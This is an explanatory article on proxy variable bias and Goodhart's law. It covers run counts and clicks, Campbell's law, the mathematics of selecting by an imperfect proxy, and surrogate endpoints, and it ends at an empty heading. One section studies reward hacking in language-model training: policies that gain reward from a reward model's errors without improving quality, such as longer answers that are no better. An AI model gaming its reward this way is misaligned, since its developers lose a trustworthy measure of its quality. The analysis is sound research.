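# Proxy variable bias: when counts and clicks stand in for usefulness and satisfaction

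## What a proxy measure is and how it can mislead

A proxy measure is a quantity people measure in place of the quality they care about, either because the proxy is cheaper or faster to obtain or because they have nothing else. Websites count clicks and viewing time instead of measuring satisfaction, schools use test scores in place of learning, and companies that automate office work count how often each program runs instead of measuring how much it helps. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for phenomena "that are not directly measurable". Proxy variable bias is the systematic error people make when they base decisions about the quality they care about on the proxy's value.

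Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on evaluating public programmes, distinguishes constant error, or bias, from variable error, or unreliability. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads two kilograms too high every morning, and unreliable if it reads high one day and low the next. Averaging many readings reduces the error from unreliability but not the error from bias. So if clicks misstate usefulness in a consistent direction, ten million of them can mislead as badly as ten thousand.

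### The basic terms

The *target* is the quality one wants to improve, such as usefulness to the user or satisfaction. The *proxy* is the quantity measured in its place. Many of the targets discussed here are forms of *utility*, meaning how much a person benefits from an item by that person's own standard. The proxies include *execution counts*, the number of times a tool, workflow or program has run, and *engagement*, which is logged behaviour towards content, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Servers record both during normal operation, so the data are plentiful and can be collected without asking users anything.

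Two quantities *correlate* when they tend to move together. For example, taller adults tend to be heavier. Statisticians usually express the strength of a correlation as a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. A correlation describes a group as it is, so we cannot infer from it alone what would happen to one quantity if someone raised the other.

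A proxy can mislead because of a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the proxy and the target and so makes them correlate. Large departments run more automations than small ones and save more hours in total because more people work there. Runs and hours saved would then correlate across departments even if additional runs in any one department saved no time.

An *A/B test* deals with confounders through random assignment. A company shows two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users and then compares the groups. Because only chance decides who sees which version, the groups are otherwise similar on average, and a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the version. Campbell argued for randomised experiments in general on the grounds that researchers who merely observe who takes part in a programme face "the ubiquitous confounding of selection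 and treatment", because participants differ from non-participants. But an A/B test that compares clicks shows only how the version affects clicks, not whether users are better off.

### An invented example: runs and hours saved

Suppose a company has two automations, small programs that do office tasks unattended. Automation A checks a mailbox for orders every five minutes, day and night, and usually finds none. Automation B compiles a long report once a week.

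| Over 30 days | Automation A | Automation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 8,640 | 4 |
| Runs that save time | 30 | 4 |
| Time saved by each of those runs | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Total time saved | 5 hours | 24 hours |
| Average time saved per run | about 2 seconds | 6 hours |

A manager who ranks A and B by runs puts A first by 2,160 to 1, though B saves almost five times as much time. The ranking fails because it counts every run equally, when one run of B saves more than ten thousand times as much time as one run of A. Hours saved are a better measure but still a proxy, because the 24 hours B saves are worth very little if nobody reads the report it compiles.

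Commercial software comes close to this situation. n8n's *Track usage with Insights* explains that the automation platform n8n displays the number of "production executions", which include scheduled runs and exclude manual tests. Time saved appears only if somebody enters an estimate. Under the simpler of two settings, the owner enters a number of minutes and the software applies it to every production run, whatever happened in that run. If the owner of Automation A entered ten minutes, the software would show a saving of 86,400 minutes, or 1,440 hours, which is twice the number of hours in the month. The other setting lets the owner assign minutes to the specific steps where work gets done. With that setting, A would show its true saving of 5 hours, provided that the ten-minute estimate is right.

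Failed runs also add to the count. If the mailbox goes offline for a day, A still runs 288 times and accomplishes nothing, and a platform that retried each failed run twice would log 864 runs. n8n lists failed executions separately, so a reader can subtract them, but its total also includes runs of "error workflows", programs that start when another program fails. Subtracting failures would still leave the thousands of runs in which A worked perfectly and had nothing to do.

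The count also doesn't measure how often people chose the tool. Somebody set A's schedule once, and all 8,640 runs followed from that decision. Running A every minute instead of every five would raise the count to 43,200 without changing the 30 orders or the 5 hours. Programs that a supplier switches on by default run without any decision by the user. B's count may be low because only one team has heard of it. People who never saw a tool contribute zero runs, just like people who tried it and found it useless.

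Download counts for Python software have the same problems. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, does not display them. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that the counts are highly inaccurate, that scripts can inflate them, and that having many downloads does not make a project good. A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list thread, *pypi suggestion*, noted that other sites rank packages by downloads because the number is readily available, and that it gives too much weight to automated testing and deployment systems. EuroSciPy's *PyPI in the face*, the abstract of a talk about the statistics of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, mentions a package that has 50,000 downloads a day but fails with an error when anyone installs it. Counts can also be too low. According to the talk's slides, also titled *PyPI in the face*, the standard installer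 keeps a local copy, so an ordinary user who installs the same version repeatedly is usually counted once.

Counts can still be useful if they are used properly. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a system that recommended television programmes from viewing records alone, without ratings. The paper lists reasons why these records may not show what people like: a viewer may be asleep, may have stayed on the channel after the previous show, or may have missed a programme without knowing it existed. A higher count need not mean a stronger preference either, since someone may watch a favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. But repeated viewing is evidence that the person did not watch by accident.

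Their model therefore turns each viewing record into a guess about preference and a level of confidence in that guess. Let *r* be the number of times a person has watched a show in full, with fractions for partial viewing. The model sets preference to 1 if *r* is above zero and to 0 otherwise, with a confidence of 1 + α*r*, where the researchers set the constant α to 40. A show that someone has watched twice gets a preference of 1 with confidence 81, a show watched to 70 per cent gets a preference of 1 with confidence 29, and an unwatched show gets 0 with confidence 1. During training, the penalty for contradicting a guess is larger when confidence in it is higher. Hu and colleagues report that separating preference from confidence was essential to better predictions. The method relies on each viewing being at least partly a fresh choice, so it would not work for the 8,640 runs of Automation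 A.

### Misreporting, and deterioration under pressure

In all these cases the proxy is inaccurate as a measure of the target, even though nobody has tried to raise the proxy. A would outrank B even if nobody read the ranking. A separate problem begins when people or algorithms optimise the proxy by choosing or changing things to raise the number.

Suppose the company announces that it will fund whichever automations run most often. The owner of A shortens the interval to one minute, and the owner of B cuts the report into a hundred pieces and gives each its own run. Both counts rise, but the company has paid for changes that save no extra hours, and the count is now a worse indicator of usefulness. An algorithm can cause the same problem without any intention to cheat. A program that searches thousands of items for the ones with the most clicks will also find those whose clicks most overstate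 their usefulness.

Misreporting and deterioration call for different remedies. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists choosing metrics closer to the true goals as one of two problems in metric design, and warns that naive use of a metric can distort a system in ways that undermine the original goal. A closer metric corrects misreporting, but it may still deteriorate once somebody's budget depends on it.

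Economists call this deterioration Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who had worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the definitions that the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities lean on it to control something.

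He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). His modesty is reasonable, since the oil shock and a property boom and bust had disturbed the same years, as he acknowledged. A series that a bank selects for its excellent past record has also probably had some luck, so part of the disappointment would have come even if nobody had reacted to the policy. His own explanation is that people under a new form of control have an incentive to change their behaviour, and the authorities have an incentive to make their own targets look met.

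Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, and presented a version of his paper in 1974, before the Sydney conference. The more heavily people rely on a numerical indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, the more it will face "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to damage the very activity it should be monitoring. Under what is now called Campbell's law, the indicator becomes less accurate and the activity it measures also gets worse.

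Campbell described an American employment office that judged staff by the number of cases they handled, which made interviews quick and ineffective. When the office counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal. He described the same problem in Soviet factories, where total weight and number of items were useful summaries of output until planners made them goals. Nail factories made the largest nails when their goal was set in tonnes and the smallest when it was set in number of items. Some companies have since created a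 similar incentive with leaderboards of AI tokens, the units of text that suppliers use to meter the use of language models.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose paraphrase reads: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the proxy, the number people aim at, and not the quality behind it. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the spread of audit procedures in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, or 2.1, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. She took the connection to Goodhart from Hoskin (1996), who argued that a measure that is also a goal mixes a description of what people do with a demand about what they ought to do.

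Strathern's version is the easiest to remember and makes the strongest claim. Read literally, it implies that no exam or sales goal is a good measure, whereas Goodhart said that regularities "tend to" collapse, and Campbell said that the damage grows with use. Campbell's version fits the evidence better. His own paper includes two apparent exceptions, the American census and cost-of-living index, which he judged relatively immune to distortion. He wanted researchers to find out why. Later writers have formalized the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), for example, distinguishes several ways in which pursuing a metric becomes useless or harmful.

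### "Proxy variable" in econometrics

Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, use "proxy variable" more narrowly to mean a stand-in for an explanatory variable they cannot observe. Suppose an economist wants to estimate how much a year of schooling raises wages. Ability also raises wages, and abler people tend to stay in school longer, but the data contain no record of ability. Without one, the estimate for schooling would include part of the effect of ability, so the economist adds a test score to the equation. This works to the extent that the score tracks ability closely and the part of ability it misses is unrelated to schooling. Clicks and run counts are used differently, because they replace the outcome itself and people choose between options to raise them, whereas the test score only helps correct the estimate for schooling and nobody is trying to raise it.

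### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Finding out that a proxy is wrong requires some other information about the target, and different kinds of research get it in different ways. Theorists define the proxy and the target mathematically, then prove how far selecting for the proxy raises the target. The proof shows what follows from the assumptions, but not whether a particular website or office satisfies them. Researchers who train AI models or build benchmarks can measure quality again with a more resource-intensive test and track both measurements during optimisation. The second test is usually also a proxy, but a better one.

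Randomised experiments on live services give the firmest evidence about causes, and they involve real users. But they cover only the outcomes that the company records during the experiment, so they are informative about usefulness mainly when the company adds a survey or waits for a slower outcome, such as whether people still use the service months later. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly about the target, but the answers depend on who replies and how the questions are worded. Organisations' records are the natural place to study how employees behave when their pay or standing depends on a number and they have had months to adapt to it, though these records rarely include a comparison group. Campbell took his own evidence for the corruption of indicators seriously, even though he called it "predominantly anecdotal".

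## Mathematics of choosing by an imperfect proxy

Theorists usually write the problem as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *M* (the measure) is the proxy, *G* (the goal) is the target, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them for a given option. Suppose a website editor can promote 100 of 10,000 articles and picks those with the most clicks, hoping they are also the most useful to readers. An article with a click score of 8 that deserves a 5 for usefulness has a discrepancy of 3. Sorting by *M* brings up articles with a high *G* and articles with a high ξ, and the editor cannot tell them apart. The gain in usefulness depends on how widely ξ varies and, under strong selection, on how often it takes extreme values.

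### The normal case

In the simplest case, *M* and *G* are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average *G* of articles with a given *M* rises in a straight line with *M*. We can measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and about one article in six lies more than one standard deviation above it. If ρ is the correlation between *M* and *G*, an article *m* standard deviations above average in clicks is, on average, ρ*m* standard deviations above average in usefulness. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the middle, so the promoted articles are on average 2.67ρ standard deviations above average in usefulness.

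| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 | Perfect proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average *G* of the top 10% by *M* | 0.53 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Average *G* of the top 1% by *M* | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Average *G* of the top 0.1% by *M* | 1.01 | 3.03 | 3.37 |
| Chance that an article with above-average *M* has below-average *G* | 40% | 14% | 0% |

The last row comes from the formula 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives an even chance when ρ is 0. An editor with the weaker proxy loses 70 per cent of the possible gain, and about one in five of the articles in the top 1 per cent, ranked by that proxy, is less useful than average. But selecting by the proxy still raises average usefulness, and stricter selection raises it more. If clicks are free to collect and the editor has no better measure, sorting by them is better than choosing at random.

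The editor will also overestimate what the selection has achieved. When ξ is independent of *G*, only a share ρ² of an article's lead in *M* reflects a lead in *G*. At ρ = 0.3 that share is 9 per cent, so an article 10 points ahead on the proxy is probably only about 0.9 points ahead on the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat. Its remedy is to "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each score towards the average. Shrinking corrects the editor's expectations, but if every score shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking does not change.

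The proxy becomes less informative among the selected articles as selection gets stricter. If the overall correlation is 0.9, the correlation is about 0.54 within the top 1 per cent and about 0.36 within the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this correlation tends to zero for normal distributions, though extremely slowly. The average *G* still keeps rising. A low correlation among options that have already passed a strict test therefore does not prove that the test was bad.

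### Heavy-tailed discrepancies

Extreme discrepancies are very rare under a bell curve. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Power laws are the standard example. If the chance of a discrepancy larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³, doubling *x* always makes that chance eight times smaller.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when ξ and *G* are independent, the effect of strong selection depends on how the tail of ξ compares with that of *G*. They call the Goodhart effect weak when the correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected options falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative, making further selection harmful.

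Their example of a weak effect has a target that takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, and an exponential discrepancy, which here averages 0.1. If the editor sets a bar of 1 for *M*, no article can clear it on usefulness alone, so each one also needs a large enough discrepancy. Because the discrepancy is exponential, raising the bar by another 0.1 divides every article's chance of clearing it by about 2.7, whether the article is excellent or useless. The mix of articles above the bar therefore stops changing, and their average usefulness stops rising.

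Now suppose instead that the discrepancy follows a power law, with a smallest value of 0.1 and a chance of exceeding *x* that falls as 1/*x*³. To clear a bar of 2, an article with *G* = 1 needs a discrepancy of 1 and an article with *G* = 0 needs a discrepancy of 2, so the better article is eight times as likely to succeed. To clear a bar of 11 they need 10 and 11, and the better article is only a third more likely to succeed. Once the bar is high enough, usefulness hardly affects an article's chances. Working out the average usefulness for both cases gives these figures:

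| Share of articles selected | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 30% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Over all articles, the power-law proxy correlates more strongly with usefulness than the other proxy does, at 0.96 against 0.94. An editor who chose by correlation would pick it, and would do slightly better when promoting the top 10 per cent but much worse when promoting the top 0.1 per cent.

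The correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected articles turns negative because articles with *G* = 0 overshoot the bar by more. With a bar of 2, they exceed it by 1 on average, while articles with *G* = 1 exceed it by only 0.5. Even so, the average *G* of the selected articles never drops below 0.50, which the editor could get by choosing at random. "Harm" in this model means doing worse than with milder selection.

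El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. The formula gives 48 per cent for ρ = 0.9 (the paper prints 49) and 14 per cent for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which almost no ranking in use would reach. The rule assumes that the discrepancy between proxy and target is independent of the target and has a heavy tail, that the target has an upper limit, and that the correlation is close to 1. Below about ρ = 0.71 the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which is meaningless.

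The rule is a good reason to distrust a high correlation, but it doesn't reliably show how strict selection should be. Even where these assumptions hold, it gives only an order of magnitude. For the power-law proxy in the table, it gives 30 per cent, but average usefulness keeps rising until the editor selects about the top 8 per cent. Harm can start far later when the target also follows a power law. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the rule gives one in 256, but the strong effect appears only at about one in four million. If the target has the heavier tail, the proxy improves as selection gets stricter, because the correlation among the selected options approaches 1. That might describe a website where a few articles are thousands of times as useful as the rest.

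### When the discrepancy depends on the target

The independence assumption is often unrealistic. For example, a misleading headline may win clicks for the articles that disappoint readers most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and analyzes two cases.

In one of them *G* and ξ are jointly normal but correlated. As long as *G* varies more than ξ, the average *G* of the selected options still rises without limit as the bar rises, while the correlation between *M* and *G* among them falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. The dependence between *G* and ξ changes only how fast the average *G* rises. Suppose *G* has a variance of 1 and ξ a variance of 0.25 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If they are independent, raising the bar by one point eventually adds 0.80 points to the average *G*. If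 useful articles tend to get too much credit, with a covariance of 0.25, the gain is only 0.71. If they tend to get too little, with a covariance of −0.25, the gain is 1.00, because an article that clears a high bar despite being underrated must be very good.

In their other case, the target follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the target is smallest. As the bar *m* rises, the average *G* of the selected options falls towards 0 roughly as (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a bar of 10, the average is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and about 0.001 for *b* = 4. A lighter tail lowers the average further, the reverse of what happens under independence, because it confines discrepancies of a given large size to even smaller values of *G*.

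Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for a target that falls to its minimum. They would call the power-law case in the table weak, because its average falls only to 0.50. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong because the correlation turns negative, and this section follows their usage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the target *G* has no minimum. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of *G*, but its tail gets heavier as *G* gets worse. As selection on *M* becomes stricter, it favours the options with the heaviest tails, and the average *G* of the selected options falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the discrepancy would not reveal the problem.

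El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a small recommendation program that suggests an item, asks the user for more or less of some quality, and adjusts. They drew 100,000 versions that differed in the size of the adjustment. Each version's proxy score came from a simulated user whose tastes shifted little with exposure, and its target score came from one whose tastes shifted more easily. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a target score of 986, while the best target score was 56,539. They acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real services, but it does show that a plausible mistake about users can produce a heavy-tailed discrepancy even when the simulation doesn't assume one.

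### Heavy tails under a penalty for change

Developers of language models choose by an imperfect proxy when they train on human feedback. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The score is *M*, the quality the developers want is *G*, and the reward model's error is ξ. Since the reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, the developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original language model. They maximise

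average *M* − β × *D*, with *D* = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*).

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the new and original models, respectively, give to an output, the sum runs over all outputs, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models behave identically and grows as they become less alike.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty gives no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's outputs score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new model could score above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave like the original. Its average score would rise by at least 10 or so, and *D* would be about 0.15. If it instead scored above a million one time in 100,000, the average would rise by as much, but *D* would be only about 0.0003. With an exponential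 tail, *D* would be close to 10 in both cases, because the original model would produce such outputs far more rarely. So under a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the original.

Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time, so if *G* has a light tail, the model's average quality is no better than the original's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof doesn't require ξ and *G* to be independent, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely both grow during training, in which case quality may also rise.

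The paper also shows that if ξ is light-tailed and independent of *G*, and *G* has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. It shows that independence is essential with an example in which *G* is normal and the proxy is exact except for ordinary options, those within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normal error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors. The paper gives the average *G* of the selected options as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because the best of the ordinary options need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, and smaller errors are more likely. The example still shows that independence is needed, because average *G* levels off at 1 as selection gets stricter, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

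### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy with no random error can still fail if it covers only part of the target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that changes the world step by step with limited resources. People care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them.

One of their examples is a recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they have the system maximise the sum of those two.

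Suppose that revenue and quality of engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. The target starts at 16 and the proxy at 2. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the target and proxy both rise until all four attributes reach 5, where the target peaks at 20 and the proxy is 10. If the system continues, the proxy rises to 14.1 and the target falls to 14.1, below its starting value, with diversity and well-being both at 0. In terms of *M* = *G* + ξ, the discrepancy ξ is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. It rises from −14 to 0 because the system reduces those attributes to raise the proxy.

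Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Maximising the proxy eventually takes the target below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the numerical example, the floor of 0 limits the damage to about 2 points. The theorem is therefore most worrying for attributes with no natural floor, and has little bearing on a service whose worst outcome is minor, such as mild boredom.

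Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. The first is for the system to hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in the target. They acknowledge that holding these attributes constant is hard when nobody has a complete list of them. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the system moves slowly between revisions and sacrifices an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy.

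### Four variants of the Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification makes it easier to see what these models leave out.

| Variant | Mechanism | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high *M* also selects for a high ξ | The most-clicked articles are less useful than their clicks suggest |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where *M* and *G* are related differently | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit |
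| Causal | Someone raises *M* in a way that does not raise *G* | A teacher alters test scores |
| Adversarial | Other people or programs with their own goals react to the use of *M* | In a story from colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

With normal distributions, the effect is purely regressional. Heavy tails make regressional and extremal effects harder to distinguish, because the discrepancy has the same distribution for every article but the usual relation between *M* and *G* fails at high values of *M*. The model with omitted attributes is mainly extremal, since trades that are beneficial at first become ruinous later.

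The mathematics of selection largely leaves out causal effects. Choosing among finished articles doesn't change them, but rewriting headlines to win clicks may raise *M* without changing *G*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how training against a reward model affects quality, gives the example of answers whose length and quality both depend on how informative they are. A reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

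None of the theorems covers adversarial effects, such as writers changing what they write once they learn that clicks decide promotion. Goodhart explained his law by such reactions, and they were Campbell's main concern. An organisation could therefore ruin a proxy by paying people according to it, even if the proxy's discrepancy is light-tailed.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, criticizes this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since regressional error occurs even when nobody reacts to the measure. But that is also a good reason to name it separately, because shrinking the scores corrects for regressional error but does nothing about cheating.

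### Finding out the tail in practice

To apply the tail theorems, the editor would need to know how often extreme discrepancies occur, which requires measuring *G*. Suppose the editor pays expert readers to rate 1,000 randomly chosen articles. In the two invented cases above, about 7 of these articles would have a discrepancy above 0.5 if the tail is exponential and about 8 if it follows a power law, a difference too small for an audit of that size to detect. The difference becomes clear only above 1, where the expected number of articles is 0.05 in the exponential case and 1 in the power-law case. Even in the power-law case, more than a third of such audits would include no article with a discrepancy above 1 and would therefore miss the heavy tail.

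Rating articles from the top of the click ranking would be far more efficient. The editor only needs to know whether average usefulness still rises as selection gets stricter, not the exact shape of the tail. In the power-law case, average usefulness falls from 0.92 in the top 10 per cent to 0.85 in the top 1 per cent and 0.72 in the top 0.1 per cent, and a hundred accurate ratings in each group would probably reveal the decline. The theorems describe ever stricter selection, but only a limited range matters to an editor with 10,000 articles, who can't be more selective than one in 10,000.

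Kwa and colleagues tried a less direct method on two openly available reward models. They had no measurements of true quality, so they examined the tail of the reward itself, reasoning that a light-tailed sum rarely has heavy-tailed parts. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it could have missed a heavy tail.

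However, a light tail does not guarantee that optimizing a proxy is safe. Other researchers had found that training against small reward models eventually lowers quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that other reward models may have heavier tails. Testing only the tail of the reward would miss such dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list diagnosing strong Goodhart effects as an open problem, because the available sample of discrepancies may be biased or too small and independence is hard to check.

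Designers can sometimes change the tail instead of estimating it. Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case. But if the target is itself heavy-tailed, a cap introduces a new discrepancy: a trading program whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Averaging several proxies with independent errors reduces the typical error, but the average error still has a tail as heavy as the heaviest of the individual errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest borrowing methods from robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

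Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy in advance, because the target can't be written down as a formula, and they regard the strong Goodhart effect as a "plausible default". This is an argument about likelihood, not a theorem, and the missing formula matters less than they suggest. The editor has no formula for usefulness either, but can still ask readers about the top-ranked articles. Their argument is more convincing for options that don't exist yet, since the editor can learn little from ratings of today's articles about the ones that people or programs will write once clicks decide what gets promoted.

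## Why a strong correlation can still mislead

Clicks and satisfaction may correlate almost perfectly across readers, and a rewritten headline may still raise clicks while making readers less satisfied.

Suppose a website shows one article to many users and gives a random half of them a sensational headline. Let *T* be 1 for these users and 0 for the others. Let *U* be a user's interest in the subject, which has a variance of 4 across users. Clicks on the article and the pages linked from it, measured from a suitable baseline, are

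*C* = *U* + *T*,

and satisfaction is

*Y* = *U* + 0.2*C* − 0.7*T*.

Interested users click more and are more satisfied. Each click adds 0.2 to satisfaction because the linked pages are worth reading. The sensational headline directly lowers satisfaction by 0.7 because the article delivers less than the headline leads readers to expect. Replacing clicks (*C*) with interest plus the headline (*U* + *T*) gives satisfaction as *Y* = 1.2*U* − 0.5*T*, so the headline raises clicks by 1 and lowers satisfaction by 0.5 overall.

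The correlation between clicks and satisfaction is still 0.94. *T* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The variance of *C* is 4.25, the variance of *Y* is 5.82, and their covariance is 1.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 4.675. Dividing the covariance by the square root of 4.25 × 5.82 gives 0.94.

An analyst could put three different values on one extra click:

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction per extra click |
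| --- | --- |
| Between users who differ by one click | +1.10 |
| For the same user and headline, if one click were added | +0.20 |
| Between the two headlines | −0.50 |

Only the last number helps the editor decide between the headlines, and the editor can't get it from click logs. The correlation is high because differences in users' interest affect their behaviour far more than the headline does. Even if the headline lowered satisfaction by 2, the correlation would still be 0.80. Among users who saw the same headline, the correlation is exactly 1, because interest alone determines both clicks and satisfaction. So the editor would have seen a perfect correlation before anyone wrote the sensational headline.

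If an A/B test recorded only clicks, it would be a mistake to use the 1.10 from the comparison between users to estimate how much the headline's extra click changed satisfaction.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians have studied this mistake for decades, because researchers running drug trials often cannot wait for the outcome that matters. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe clinically meaningful outcomes as direct measures of how patients "feel, function, and survive". Researchers may instead measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and use it to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.

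Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. The sensational headline is an example, with effects of +1, +0.2 and −0.5 respectively. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several formal criteria then in use.

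VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, describes the paradox more broadly, requiring only a strong positive correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. He identifies three ways it can arise.

One reason a strong correlation can mislead is that a change can affect the outcome directly as well as through the surrogate. The headline raises satisfaction by 0.2 through the extra click, but it also lowers it by 0.7 by disappointing readers.

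Another reason is confounding between the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose the headline has no direct effect on satisfaction and clicks waste people's time, so that *Y* = 2*U* − 0.5*C*. Interested users still click more and are more satisfied, and the correlation between clicks and satisfaction is 0.95. But each click lowers satisfaction by 0.5, so a headline that produces more clicks also lowers satisfaction. This case fits VanderWeele's description but not the definition by Chen and colleagues, because the clicks themselves do harm.

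The paradox can also arise when the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people but the outcome depends on it in another. Suppose a site starts sending reminder e-mails. Casual users, 80 per cent of the total, visit once more each week but gain nothing from the visit. Regular users, the other 20 per cent, are annoyed by the e-mails and visit once less, and each visit is worth 2 points of satisfaction to them. Average visits rise by 0.6, and an extra visit is worth 0.4 points to the average user. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of 0.24 points, but average satisfaction falls by 0.4. This happens even though the e-mails affect satisfaction only through visits, and it would still happen if a perfect experiment had measured the average value of a visit.

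*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents VanderWeele's analysis as three questions to ask before trusting a surrogate: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether confounding might explain the association, and whether the treatment and the surrogate might affect different people. If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can be more confident in the surrogate. These judgements are subjective, but a website team can make them in an afternoon, and asking about direct harm would have revealed the problem with the sensational headline.

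### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

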